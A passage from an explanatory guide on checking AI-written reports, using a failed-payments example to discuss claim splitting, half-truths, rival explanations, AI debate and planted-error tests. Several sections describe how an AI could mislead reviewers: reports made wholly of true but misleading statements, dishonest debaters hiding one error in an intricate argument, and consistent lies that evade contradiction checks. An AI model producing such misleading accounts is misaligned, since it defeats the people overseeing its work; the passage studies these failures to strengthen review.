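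Where no reference exists, the shop can give the judge the log alone, ask for a timeline and a likely cause, and only then show it the report. This keeps the report from influencing the judge's answer. Zhou and colleagues tried a weaker form, in which the judge could see the answer it was judging but had to solve the problem first. The hit rate still fell as the writers got stronger. On hard problems, the judge's own answer will often be wrong, so when it disagrees with the report, the shop should send the report to a person rather than reject it automatically.

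Narrow questions can also help. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) found that one general judge agreed poorly with human experts on 80 solutions, while a set of judges that each looked for one kind of flaw agreed with them closely. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a related method that rewrites a proof as separate modules and checks each one. At the shop, one judge could check only the times, and another only whether the stated cause came before its effect.

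The shop should also choose a judge from a different model family than the writer and measure how many errors both models miss, since models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. Even with these precautions, the judge needs the log. Without it, a judge from either family that solves the problem first will probably guess that the errors began just after the update, then treat the report's claim that they began minutes afterward as confirmation.

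## Checking claims against sources outside the text

A reviewer who opens the log only when a sentence looks odd will miss the minutes-after claim, because it looks fine. Claim splitting means breaking a text into single statements and checking each one, however natural it sounds. This method needs a source to check against, and it can fail completely when an account is misleading but every sentence in it is true.

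### The procedure on the payments report

The reviewer first splits the report into claims that can each be true or false separately. The sentence "Engineers removed the update at 15:10, which ended the failure" contains two claims. The reviewer can use the log to confirm that engineers removed the update, but not that removing it ended the failure.

Next, the reviewer restores the context each claim needs. For example, "Errors began minutes after the update" becomes "the first card-payment errors of this failure came minutes after engineers installed the update at 14:00". Without the words "first" and "card-payment", a reviewer could find an unrelated error at 14:06 and mark the claim as supported.

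The reviewer then ranks the claims by asking whether the diagnosis would still hold if each one were false. Suppose the report makes 12 claims, one of them false, and the reviewer has time to check three. Checking three at random will find the false claim only 25% of the time. A reviewer who starts with the claims the diagnosis depends on will reach the minutes-after claim almost at once.

For each claim, the reviewer looks for a source that the report's author did not supply. If the AI system attached a chart of the errors, the chart could be wrong in the same way as the report, so the reviewer opens the log itself. The reviewer then records whether the source supports the claim, refutes it or does not settle it:

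| Claim, with its context | Would the diagnosis survive without it? | Source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first card-payment errors came minutes after the 14:00 update | No | Server log, which has an error at 13:20 | Refuted |
| The update reached the machines that handle card payments | No | Server log | Supported |
| The update contained a fault that could stop payments | No | A test of the update, which nobody has run | Not found |
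| Payments recovered after 15:10 | Perhaps | Card company's records | Supported |
| The engineer on duty removed the update | Yes | Staff rota | Supported |

*CREDENCE* (2026) gives a rule for combining such verdicts. If a source refutes any part of a claim, the whole claim is refuted. If no part is refuted but the evidence leaves at least one unsettled, the verdict is "not found". Without splitting, strong evidence for two parts can obscure the evidence against a third. The shop should apply this rule only to claims that the diagnosis needs. Otherwise, a mistake about who was on duty would cause a correct diagnosis to be rejected.

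### Automated versions

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced an early automated version for text written by LLMs. It splits a text into short statements with one piece of information each, looks each one up in a chosen source, and calculates

FActScore = supported statements ÷ all statements

In the FActScore study, three AI systems wrote biographies of 183 people, and human annotators checked each claim against Wikipedia. On average, Wikipedia supported 58.3% of the claims in ChatGPT's biographies and 71.5% of those in biographies by PerplexityAI, which could search the web. Scoring whole sentences would have been too coarse, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Human checking cost about $4 per biography, and an automated version estimated the scores with an error of less than 2%.

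The score weights every statement equally. A payments report with 24 true statements and the false minutes-after claim would score 96%, although its diagnosis is wrong. Leaving facts out also doesn't lower a text's score.

A low score doesn't show how much of a text is false. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported statements. Individual Wikipedia sentences contradicted 13 of them. Another seven counted as errors only after a search of the whole page, often because the page omitted something it should have mentioned if it were true. The shop's reviewer would need to tell these cases apart, since the reviewer can't refute a claim about the payment machines with a log that doesn't cover them.

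SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, searches the web instead of relying on one fixed source. According to *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), an LLM splits the text and restores the context of each claim in a separate step. It then writes a search query, refines it based on the results, and stops after five queries, keeping the top three results from each. These searches would not expose the minutes-after claim, because the shop's log is not on the web.

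### Errors made in splitting

Metropolitansky and Larson compared SAFE's way of splitting with three others, including their own, Claimify. They used 396 answers written by Microsoft Copilot.

| Method | Claims that follow from the original text | Checkable information that the claims cover |
|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% |

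VeriScore rarely distorted the text but left out almost half of the checkable content. DnD left out the least, but about one in nine of its claims did not follow from the text, so a checker could refute something the author never wrote. Claimify drops a sentence if it can't determine what it means. A human reviewer should look at any dropped sentence, because nobody has checked it.

Lost context is a bigger problem. In one example, John Smith expresses support for government regulations on a podcast about electric vehicles. If the claim is only "John Smith supports government regulations", a search might find that Smith opposes regulating AI, and a checker would wrongly refute the claim. To measure how often this matters, the researchers rewrote each claim with as much context as possible and searched for evidence on both versions. For about a fifth of the claims from every method, the context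 changed the verdict or showed that the evidence did not support the full claim. The verdict changed for roughly one claim in eight. Some of these changes may be due to the two searches returning different pages.

Later checks by hand found fewer faults. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports on 410 claims split from 15 AI answers. One claim misstated the original, 13 needed more context, and the splitting left out three others. *VetScore* (2026), a method for checking answers about animal health, had problems in 11 of 120 splits, and correcting them hardly changed the scores. The one-in-five figure counts claims that look complete but misdirect a search, so neither check conflicts with it.

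A checker can also split a claim into too few parts. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a recurring error in which a model failed to split a statement with several parts, then accepted it on evidence for only some of them. At the shop, "engineers removed the update at 15:10, which ended the failure" could pass this way because the log confirms the removal.

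### Whether splitting improves the verdict

Splitting claims into smaller parts does not reliably make an AI checker more accurate. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that it made almost no difference for GPT-4 and had mixed results for specialised checkers, at two to four times the cost. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), splitting made verdicts on numerical claims worse, mainly because some of the resulting questions led the LLM to side issues. Ranking the claims first might reduce that problem.

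Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, offer an explanation for the mixed results. They split 399 claims posted on Twitter during breaking news into 1,169 parts, and annotators picked out the sentences in news articles relevant to each part. Splitting helped an LLM judge the whole claim when each part came with its own evidence. When the researchers instead repeated all the evidence after every part, splitting did not help and often made the LLM's judgments worse. In the most favourable tests, the LLM also received the annotators' correct verdicts on the parts, which a real checker would not have.

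When an LLM judged the parts itself, a cautious "unverified" harmed the final verdict less than a confident mistake did. The shop should therefore let its checker answer "not found", and should put the few log entries from around 13:20 and 14:00 next to the "minutes after" claim instead of putting the whole log after every claim.

### Accounts that are mostly true

People who lie often mix their lies with truth. Loconte and Kleinberg (2025), in *When lies are mostly truthful*, had 1,042 people write a truthful account of an event from their own lives, such as a car accident. Each person also wrote a version with lies that would gain them something, such as a bigger insurance payment, and marked the lies. The typical deceptive version was about two-thirds true, and its lies drew largely on the writer's own past experience.

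An LLM trained to distinguish truthful accounts from deceptive ones was right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The two versions differed very little in wording. The model, Llama-3-8B, was small and saw only the text, so the result does not show how well a checker with outside sources would do.

A few random checks can also give false comfort. If an account contains 12 claims and four are false, three random checks will find nothing wrong about a quarter of the time:

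(8 × 7 × 6) ÷ (12 × 11 × 10) = 0.25

### When every sentence is true

Suppose the AI system writes a different report on the failed payments: "Engineers installed an update at 14:00. Customers complained at 14:10 that they could not pay. Engineers removed the update at 15:10, and payments recovered at 15:15." The shop's records confirm every sentence, but they also contain two events that the report omits:

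| Time | Event | In the report? |
|---|---|---|
| 13:20 | Payment errors begin | No |
| 14:00 | Engineers install the update | Yes |
| 14:10 | Customers complain | Yes |
| 15:10 | Engineers remove the update | Yes |
| 15:12 | An outage at the card network ends | No |
| 15:15 | Payments recover | Yes |

This report gets a perfect FActScore, but a reader will still conclude that the update caused the failure and that removing it fixed the problem. A checker who splits the text into separate claims will never find the false claim that the errors began after the update, because it is no longer in the text and readers infer it to complete the story.

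In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) tested checkers on a related kind of deception, in which the events are true but their order is false. In their example, Mike is violent towards Amy, who leaves him and later goes out with John. A retelling that puts the outing first makes it seem to have provoked the violence.

The researchers started with 1,303 accurate summaries of books and television episodes. An LLM listed the events in each summary, a program shuffled them, and the LLM wrote a smooth new account of them in the shuffled order. People read a sample of these accounts and judged at least 94% at each difficulty level to be coherent.

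The researchers measured how often a checker scored an accurate summary higher than a misleading one. Random guessing would do this 50% of the time.

| Checker, all using GPT-4o mini | Average | Most events out of order | Fewest events out of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 50.5% | 50.9% | 49.7% |
| Reading the whole text | 64.2% | 68.8% | 58.6% |
| DoveScore | 65.3% | 69.1% | 57.9% |

GPT-4o mini scored almost 14 points lower when it split the text than when it judged the text whole, because splitting lost the order of events. It is an old, small model, and a current one would probably do better on the whole text. A better model would not fix this problem in FActScore, because FActScore judges every statement separately.

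DoveScore, the researchers' own method, also compares the order of events in the text with their order in the source. Its order score is one minus the share of event pairs that are in the wrong order. The original payments report wrongly puts the update before the first error. Its four events (the update, the first error, the removal and the recovery) form six pairs, and only that one is wrong. The order score therefore drops only to 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83, even though the error ruins the diagnosis. The all-true report would score 1, because its four events are in the right order.

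Checkers that look for omissions have a better chance of catching half-truths. *The Missing Parts* (Tang, Wang and Tung, 2025) presents a set of 15,000 political claims and a method that infers what a claim is meant to suggest, then looks for omitted facts that would undermine it. Adding this method to existing checkers raised their F1 score on half-true claims by up to 16 points. F1 combines the share of half-truths found with the share of flags that are right. *Debating the Unspoken* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still describes half-truths as a blind spot for fact-checking systems. AI agents shown individually true fragments often accept conclusions that the fragments do not support (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026, *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*).

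The reviewer at the shop can adapt the procedure by writing down what the report leads a reader to believe, such as "the errors began after 14:00", and checking that as if the report had stated it. The reviewer can also read the records for the whole afternoon, starting well before the update, and list what the report leaves out. A reviewer who looks up only the times in the report will miss the entry for 13:20. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) uses a separate label for evidence that seems to support a claim until one considers the missing context. The shop could similarly add "true but misleading" to its three verdicts.

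### Showing a checker evidence or a verdict

Many organisations will have an AI system look up the sources and a person make the decision. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested what that person should see. Their AI checker split sentences from Gemini's answers into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for people working alone. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was correct 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of people was correct 71.3% of the time.

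The researchers then gave separate groups of people different parts of the AI's output. The table shows how often individuals were right about those 280 sentences:

| What people saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

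People with the quotations did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. Search results without selected quotations made no detectable difference, so the benefit seems to come from finding the relevant passage. When people with quotations judged the 280 doubtful sentences by majority vote and the AI judged the rest, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

These results combine false sentences that the AI accepted with true ones that it rejected, so they don't show how often people caught false sentences. People also judged single sentences, not claims within a story. As people from the same pool gained practice, their unaided accuracy on the full set rose to 82.7%, and the quotations no longer brought a clear improvement. By then, showing people the AI's full output with its confidence made them less accurate than giving them no help.

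Later studies showed people possible answers instead of evidence. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people an AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, to questions on which the AI had low confidence. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, mostly because people adopted correct suggestions. Accuracy did not improve significantly when the AI was wrong.

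In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found that groups of three people, judging by vote, were right on 36.7% of the items that the model Sonnet got wrong, but on only 20.6% when they saw up to three of Sonnet's candidate answers and reasons. The researchers had hidden Sonnet's ranking and shuffled the candidates, but people still rarely chose the correct one when Sonnet's favourite was wrong. They did not design the comparison to show cause and effect, and neither of these studies tested quotations alone.

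For now, the shop has more reason to show its reviewer the log entries for 13:20 and 14:00 than to show a "supported" label. Like the remedies that worked for Zhu and colleagues, the entries add information that the report lacks. But a program has to choose the entries, and if it shows only those from after 14:00, the reviewer will again see a misleading account made of true statements.

### Proofs that a computer checks

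In mathematics, a reviewer can check a proof without relying on its prose. The author writes the theorem and proof in the formal language of Lean, a proof-checking program that accepts the proof only if every step follows from the definitions, basic assumptions and earlier results. A word such as "clearly" can lead a human reader to overlook a missing step, but Lean rejects the proof if a step does not follow.

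In early November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory, as The Quantum Insider reported that month in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*. The theorem means that for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't get by with exponentially fewer reads of the data than a classical one. The company's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. Lean certified the proof, and human experts have also gone through and understood it, as Scott Aaronson wrote that month in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!*

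Someone still has to check that the formal statement means the same thing as the theorem in ordinary language. A person trying to prove that there are infinitely many primes might formally state only that some prime is greater than 100, and Lean would accept a correct proof of that much weaker statement. But it is far easier for a reviewer to compare a short statement with its intended meaning than to check every step of a long proof.

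Lean could also check the reasoning in the payments report, but not the times. It would correctly certify that an update at 14:00 comes before an error at 14:05. The reviewer would still have to open the log to learn that the first error came at 13:20.

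## Testing the account against a rival explanation

A reviewer who confirms every sentence in a report can still approve the wrong diagnosis, because the same facts may fit another explanation just as well. In the story model of jury decisions, jurors should become less confident when a second coherent story explains the evidence. A reviewer can apply this by deliberately building a second story, or by having a person or an AI system argue for one.

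### A rival for the payments report

Suppose the reviewer has the version of the payments report in which every sentence is true, and learns that the card network, which carries payments between shops and banks, had an outage from 13:20 to 15:12. The rival explanation is that the outage stopped the payments and the update was harmless. This explains the complaints as well as the original diagnosis does, and it also explains the recovery at 15:15, three minutes after the outage ended.

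To choose between the accounts, the reviewer needs a fact that is likely under one and unlikely under the other. If the update caused the failure, payments should have worked until 14:00, whereas if the outage caused it, errors should have started around 13:20. So the reviewer checks the log for 13:20, a time that does not appear in the report. Sanbonmatsu, Posavac and colleagues (1998) describe the same procedure in science, which Platt called strong inference. Researchers think of plausible alternatives, then collect data that can distinguish between them.

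Suppose the reviewer at first thinks the update is four times as likely as the outage to be the cause. A recovery at 15:15 is about equally likely either way, so it leaves the odds at 4 to 1. An error at 13:20 has a 95% chance if the outage was the cause, but only a 1% chance if the update was, since it would have to be a stray error. The odds for the update become

4 × 0.01 ÷ 0.95 = 0.04

or about 24 to 1 in favour of the outage.

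The direction in which a reviewer reasons about cause and effect may affect whether they think of a rival explanation. *Neglect of Alternative Causes in Predictive but Not Diagnostic Reasoning* reports three studies, one with medical professionals and two with students, in which people neglected other causes when they reasoned from a cause to its effect, but not when they reasoned from an effect back to its cause. A report that opens with a faulty update invites the reviewer to reason from cause to effect. The reviewer would do better to start with the failed payments and ask what could have caused them before reading the diagnosis.

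### Considering the opposite

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, blamed several biases on people's failure to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. They tested whether getting people to consider the opposite would reduce bias in how they take in new evidence about social issues and how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, report that it did, while simply telling people to be unbiased did not.

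Hirt and Markman found that the alternative doesn't have to be the opposite, but it does have to be plausible. In one of their experiments, 115 baseball fans read about the seven teams in a division. Most then explained how the Montreal Expos might have won it, and some of these went on to explain a win by another team. Everyone estimated the chance that the Expos would win:

| Wins that people explained | Average estimate for the Expos |
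|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| Expos | 69% |
| Expos, then Cardinals | 45% |
| Expos, then Cubs | 51% |
| Expos, then another team of their choice | 45% |
| Expos, then Marlins | 64% |

Just explaining an Expos win made it seem much more likely. Explaining a second team's win removed this effect unless that team was the Marlins, a new team that year that hardly anybody expected to win. A reviewer who considers only a far-fetched rival, such as sabotage by a competitor, may likewise remain just as confident in the original diagnosis.

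Considering one plausible rival can also bring others to mind. People who had explained a win by the Cardinals or the Cubs ranked another team, the Phillies, higher than people who had explained only an Expos win. The Phillies were leading the division at the time and went on to win it.

However, a second explanation may not remove a belief that people already held. In another experiment, students read about a successful and an unsuccessful firefighter, and the evidence showed no link between taking risks and success. On a scale from 1 to 13, where 7 meant no link, students who explained nothing averaged 8.2. Those who explained why risk-takers might succeed averaged 10.1, and those who explained two different possibilities averaged between 8.2 and 8.9. The second explanation left them about as mistaken as the students who had explained nothing. Similarly, a reviewer who always suspects updates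 would probably still suspect them after considering a second explanation.

Asking for too many reasons can backfire. In psychology experiments, people who listed many reasons for an alternative outcome ended up more convinced of the original one than people who listed only a few, perhaps because the later reasons were hard to find. So the reviewer at the shop should write down one or two rival explanations that a colleague would take seriously, and the traces each would have left in the records. The experiments measured how likely people thought an outcome was, so we don't know how many more false claims a reviewer would catch this way.

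### A table of evidence and explanations

Intelligence agencies teach a more formal method, the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). An analyst who uses it works through roughly these steps:

1. List every explanation that could be true.
2. List the evidence and mark whether each item is consistent with each explanation.
3. Give little weight to items that fit every explanation, since they cannot help to choose between them.
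4. Prefer the explanation with the least evidence against it, not the one with the most evidence for it.
5. Check how much the result depends on a few items, and note what future evidence would change it.

For the payments report, the table might look like this:

| Evidence | The update was the cause | The outage was the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Customers complained at 14:10 | Consistent | Consistent |
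| Engineers removed the update at 15:10 | Consistent | Consistent |
| Payments recovered at 15:15 | Consistent | Consistent |
| The first error came at 13:20 | Inconsistent | Consistent |

The first three rows make the diagnosis look well supported, but they support the rival equally well. Only the last row separates the two.

The method can also lead the reviewer to reject the true explanation if the evidence comes from the report itself. The original version contained the false minutes-after claim. If the reviewer entered that claim as a row, it would be consistent with the update and inconsistent with an outage that began at 13:20. Every row therefore needs a source outside the report.

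Controlled trials have found little or no benefit from ACH. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested 50 analysts at a UK intelligence organisation. Half had half a day of training in ACH and then used it. The analysts had to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They had 12 facts about him, such as the language he spoke, and knew how common each was in each tribe and how large each tribe was.

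The most probable tribe had a 46% chance of being correct. Nine of the 25 analysts using Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) chose it, compared with eight of the 24 others whose choice was clear. More analysts in the ACH group considered all 12 facts (23, compared with 17 in the other group), but only three considered the sizes of the tribes, compared with 13 in the other group. ACH does not include instructions for using such background rates.

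Few analysts followed the method closely. Only five based their choice solely on the evidence against each tribe, and only one scored the evidence consistently. The trial is therefore better evidence about ACH as analysts use it after brief training than about ACH done perfectly. It also doesn't test whether ACH exposes false evidence, because the analysts learned that the man had taken a truth serum and that everything they knew about him was accurate.

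Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) analysed the same experiment in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* and found that ACH did not make the analysts' probabilities more accurate. Adjusting the probabilities to satisfy the rules of probability, then averaging them across analysts, cut the error by 61%.

Karvetski and Mandel (2020) report in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* that Whitesmith, in a separate study, found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, nor the influence of the order of the evidence. Dhami and colleagues describe a small trial from 2008 in which ACH reduced confirmation bias in people with no experience of intelligence work, but not in people who had some.

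The table treats every row as separate evidence, so a chart that copies the log would count twice. The trials also give little reason to trust a count of the rows. The reviewer at the shop can still use the first three steps to find the fact that distinguishes the explanations.

### Showing a reviewer both sides

A reviewer who finds it hard to think of a rival can ask an AI system to argue for one. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 people judge tricky claims as true or false. Some saw a single explanation from ChatGPT, which gave its own verdict. Others saw two ChatGPT explanations side by side, one for why the claim was true and one for why it was false. The table shows how often people judged correctly:

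| What people saw | When the single explanation was right | When the single explanation was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% |
| Passages from Wikipedia | 79% | 54% |
| A single explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

The second side protected people from many of ChatGPT's mistakes, but it also led some of them to reject correct answers. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the single explanation is right. If *p* is that share, people are right equally often with one side or both when

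87*p* + 35(1 − *p*) = 73*p* + 56(1 − *p*)

which gives *p* = 0.6. ChatGPT was right about 78% of these claims, so one side did better overall. But mistakes may not be equally costly. If being misled by a wrong explanation costs five times as much as rejecting a right one, showing both sides pays until the AI system is right 88% of the time.

A later experiment fits this pattern. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people difficult questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Participants could question an AI system that had answered 75% of the questions correctly. Half of them first read the system's arguments for both possible answers. This group got 73% right, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. It did clearly better than the others on questions the system had answered wrongly. Neither group beat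 the AI system alone.

Participants in these experiments saw arguments from AI systems that are now outdated. Newer systems are right more often, which makes a second side less useful on average, but their arguments for a wrong answer may also be more convincing.

### Debate before a judge

In a debate, each side can also attack the other's argument. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person or a weaker AI system judges. They hoped refuting a lie would be easier than telling a convincing one, so honest debaters would tend to win.

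*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first experiments with debate gave mixed results. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped judges when the debaters could read a text that the judges could not. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that when debaters had no such advantage, AI judges did not consistently do better with a debate than by answering directly.

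Two more recent experiments used human judges and compared debate with a single AI adviser, whom the researchers told to argue for the truth half the time and for a falsehood otherwise:

| Experiment | Right before debate | Right after debate | Right before hearing one adviser | Right after hearing one adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, claims about COVID-19 | 63% | 70% | 61% | 60% |
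| Carro and colleagues, science and technology | 41% | 58% | 51% | 49% |

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The AI systems could cite sources for their arguments. A single AI adviser that was wrong persuaded people to abandon a correct answer about half the time.

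The comparison favours debate because a real adviser should be right much more often than half the time. Rahman and colleagues' figures imply that people were right 84% of the time when the adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. If those rates stayed the same, people would do better with a single adviser than with debate once the adviser was right about more than 70% of the claims. Like explanations for both sides, debate is most useful when the account is quite likely to be false or when approving a falsehood would have very serious consequences.

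In Carro and colleagues' experiment, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known developments in science and technology. The researchers made each debater keep to a coherent story. For example, one might argue that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed and that US policy on them in the 1970s had therefore concerned only exploratory research. The false statements were therefore story-consistent, but the researchers did not compare them with false statements that contradicted the story, so the effect of consistency remains unknown.

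The improvement from 41% to 58% is unlikely to be chance, but it overstates how well debate works. With two answers available, guessing would score 50%. The judges started below that, so even random changes of mind would have raised their score. The percentages imply about 90 judges, too few to be confident that 58% is better than guessing.

Combining several judges seemed to help. When people in a group voted separately after a debate, and confident votes counted for more, the group was right 65% of the time, compared with 46% before the debate. Discussing the debate with each other did not improve accuracy. Individual judges were right 63% of the time before talking and 62% after.

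AI judges benefited less reliably. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but lowered that of the small model Gemma-3-4B from 72% to 48%. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outnumbered judges that were right gave up the correct answer 26% of the time, while outnumbered judges that were wrong adopted it 18% of the time. Discussion among identical AI judges may therefore lead a panel away from the correct answer.

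In a simpler arrangement, an AI critic comments on a proposed answer before a judge decides. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied this with AI judges in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. According to Carro and colleagues, debate helped in that study only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A critic without the log would therefore be of little use to a reviewer who has it.

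### When a false argument is too intricate to refute

Refuting a lie can be at least as hard as telling it, because a dishonest debater can hide a single error in an argument so intricate that the opponent cannot find it. AI researchers call these obfuscated arguments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) explains how such arguments make a simple form of debate fail. In that form, one debater splits a question into smaller ones and answers each. The opponent picks an answer to dispute, and the debate continues on that answer alone.

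An example credited to Barnes uses prime numbers to illustrate the problem. Take a number with hundreds of digits that is the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly tell that the number is not prime, but finding its factors can take far too long. Suppose a dishonest debater claims it is prime. The debater divides the numbers from 2 up to its square root into 100 ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these 100 claims is false. The opponent knows there is an error but not where, so a random challenge has a 1% chance of finding it. Telling the judge that one of the claims must be false does not help, because a dishonest opponent could say the same about 100 true claims.

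In prover-estimator debate, one debater, the prover, still splits the question into smaller claims, while the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each claim is true. The estimator no longer has to find the error. In the example, it can give every claim a 99% chance of being true. Over 100 claims, this amounts to one expected error, which is enough to defeat the argument. If the prover cannot tell which claim is false either, it cannot show that any particular estimate is wrong.

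The method depends on the estimator being able to match the prover's ability to tell true claims from false ones. A prover with much more computing power might know where the error is and exploit that knowledge. The estimates may also be slightly off. In one step of the proof, which covers a prover who obfuscates again in the next round, the estimator's probability is off by at most 1/*q*² when there are *q* claims. If that held for every claim, the errors would add up to at most

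*q* × 1/*q*² = 1/*q*

or one percentage point for 100 claims.

An honest prover therefore needs an argument whose conclusion would still hold if the estimates were slightly wrong. The argument about prime numbers does not meet this requirement, because raising every estimate from 99% to 100% would turn a refuted argument into a proof. So the method offers less protection when the only argument for a true answer is a long series of steps that must all be correct. The result is also a mathematical proof about idealised debaters, not a test with human judges.

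The reviewer at the shop has an easier task, because an error at 13:20 counts against the diagnosis no matter how long the argument for it is. Obfuscation is more dangerous when no single record can settle the question, as in a safety assessment of a new AI system. There, many pieces of evidence may also share one false assumption.

### Whether an opponent exposes the falsehood

An opponent can expose a false claim or merely give the judge a second story to choose from. Si and colleagues asked people how they had decided between ChatGPT's explanations for and against a claim. The most common reason, at 42%, was that one side seemed stronger. This could mislead them, because ChatGPT sometimes invented facts for the wrong side. For the false claim that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager, the explanation against it correctly said that he ranked fifth, but the explanation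 in favour repeated that he was third and cited Wikipedia. Someone who saw only these explanations had no way to check which was right.

People are better at spotting an AI system's false answers when it contradicts itself, but a system that lies well may avoid contradictions. Recchia and colleagues examined 72 conversations in which people gave the right answer even though the AI system's original answer was wrong. In 40 of them, people had drawn out contradictory statements, pieced together the answer from several questions, or both. The researchers warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against an AI system whose false beliefs were consistent with each other.

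Pointing people towards the right check may not be enough either. In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers about 20 minutes per question to research an AI system's answers online. Half also received a list of things to look up, written by the same AI system. Experts judged that whenever the system's answer was wrong, at least one item on the list was likely to lead towards the correct answer. Yet people with the list got 73% right, compared with 74% for those without it. After their research, both groups were more confident in the system's answers, even the wrong ones.

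The shop should therefore ask an opposing AI critic for evidence the reviewer can check, as well as a better story. For example, the reviewer can look up "the log shows a payment error at 13:20, forty minutes before the update," whereas "a card-network outage explains the failure more naturally" is only another account to like or dislike. Before rejecting the report, the reviewer should open the log at that line and name the sentence or implied claim that it refutes. The reviewer should check the critic's account in the same way, because the critic could have invented an outage that fits the 13:20 error.

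## Measuring a review with planted errors

When a reviewer finds no errors in a report, either the report has none or the reviewer missed them. Estimating how likely each is requires knowing how often that reviewer catches errors. Researchers and companies measure this with planted errors, which are falsehoods deliberately added to a text before the review.

Suppose a reviewer reads a claim and does not flag it. This is evidence that the claim is true, and its strength is

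(1 − false-alarm rate) ÷ (1 − hit rate)

With a false-alarm rate of 5% and a hit rate of 85%, the strength of a clean review as evidence that a claim is true is 0.95 ÷ 0.15, or about 6 to 1. If the hit rate drops to 45%, the strength is only 1.7 to 1. If the reviewer flags true and false claims equally often, it is 1 to 1, and a clean review is no evidence.

### Writing and hiding matched pairs

To measure the effect of fit as well, the shop needs matched pairs of planted errors, one that fits the story and one that clashes with it. For example, a correct report on another failure might say that engineers installed an update at 14:10, the first error came at 14:25, and engineers removed the update at 15:10. If the shop changes the time of the first error to 14:45, the report still makes sense, but if it changes the time to 14:05, the errors start before the update that supposedly caused them.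 Both false times are 20 minutes off and differ from the true time by one digit, and a reviewer can disprove either with the same line of the log.

The shop could write one such pair for each of 20 reports and give all the reports to two reviewers. The first reviewer would get the fitting error in ten randomly chosen reports and the clashing error in the other ten, and the second would get the opposite. Each reviewer would see only one version of a report, because seeing both would reveal the test. An unusually difficult report would affect both kinds of error equally.

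The reviewers may know that the shop sometimes plants errors, but not when, where or how many. They also need instructions to flag every false statement, because otherwise a reviewer might notice the 14:45 and let it pass as harmless.

Someone who is not reviewing keeps a list of the planted errors and the original wording, and restores that wording in every report after the review. They do this even where a reviewer caught the error, since the reviewer may have replaced one wrong time with another.

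Counting false alarms requires knowing that the sentences without planted errors are true. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, compared 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. If the shop doesn't check its reports before planting errors in them, it may count a real error that a reviewer finds as a false alarm.

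### From counts to remaining errors

Suppose the two reviewers catch 9 of the 20 fitting errors and 17 of the 20 clashing ones. The hit rates are 45% and 85%, but samples of 20 are small. The 95% intervals, which show roughly what true rates are compatible with the counts, are 26% to 66% for the fitting errors and 64% to 95% for the clashing ones. Fit lowers the hit rate by 40 percentage points, with an interval of about 10 to 62. These intervals are calculated by treating each planted error as a separate trial, and they are weak evidence about other reviewers.

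The shop can use a hit rate to estimate how many errors remain after a review. If a share *e* of the claims is false, *h* is the hit rate and *a* is the false-alarm rate, the share of accepted claims that are false is

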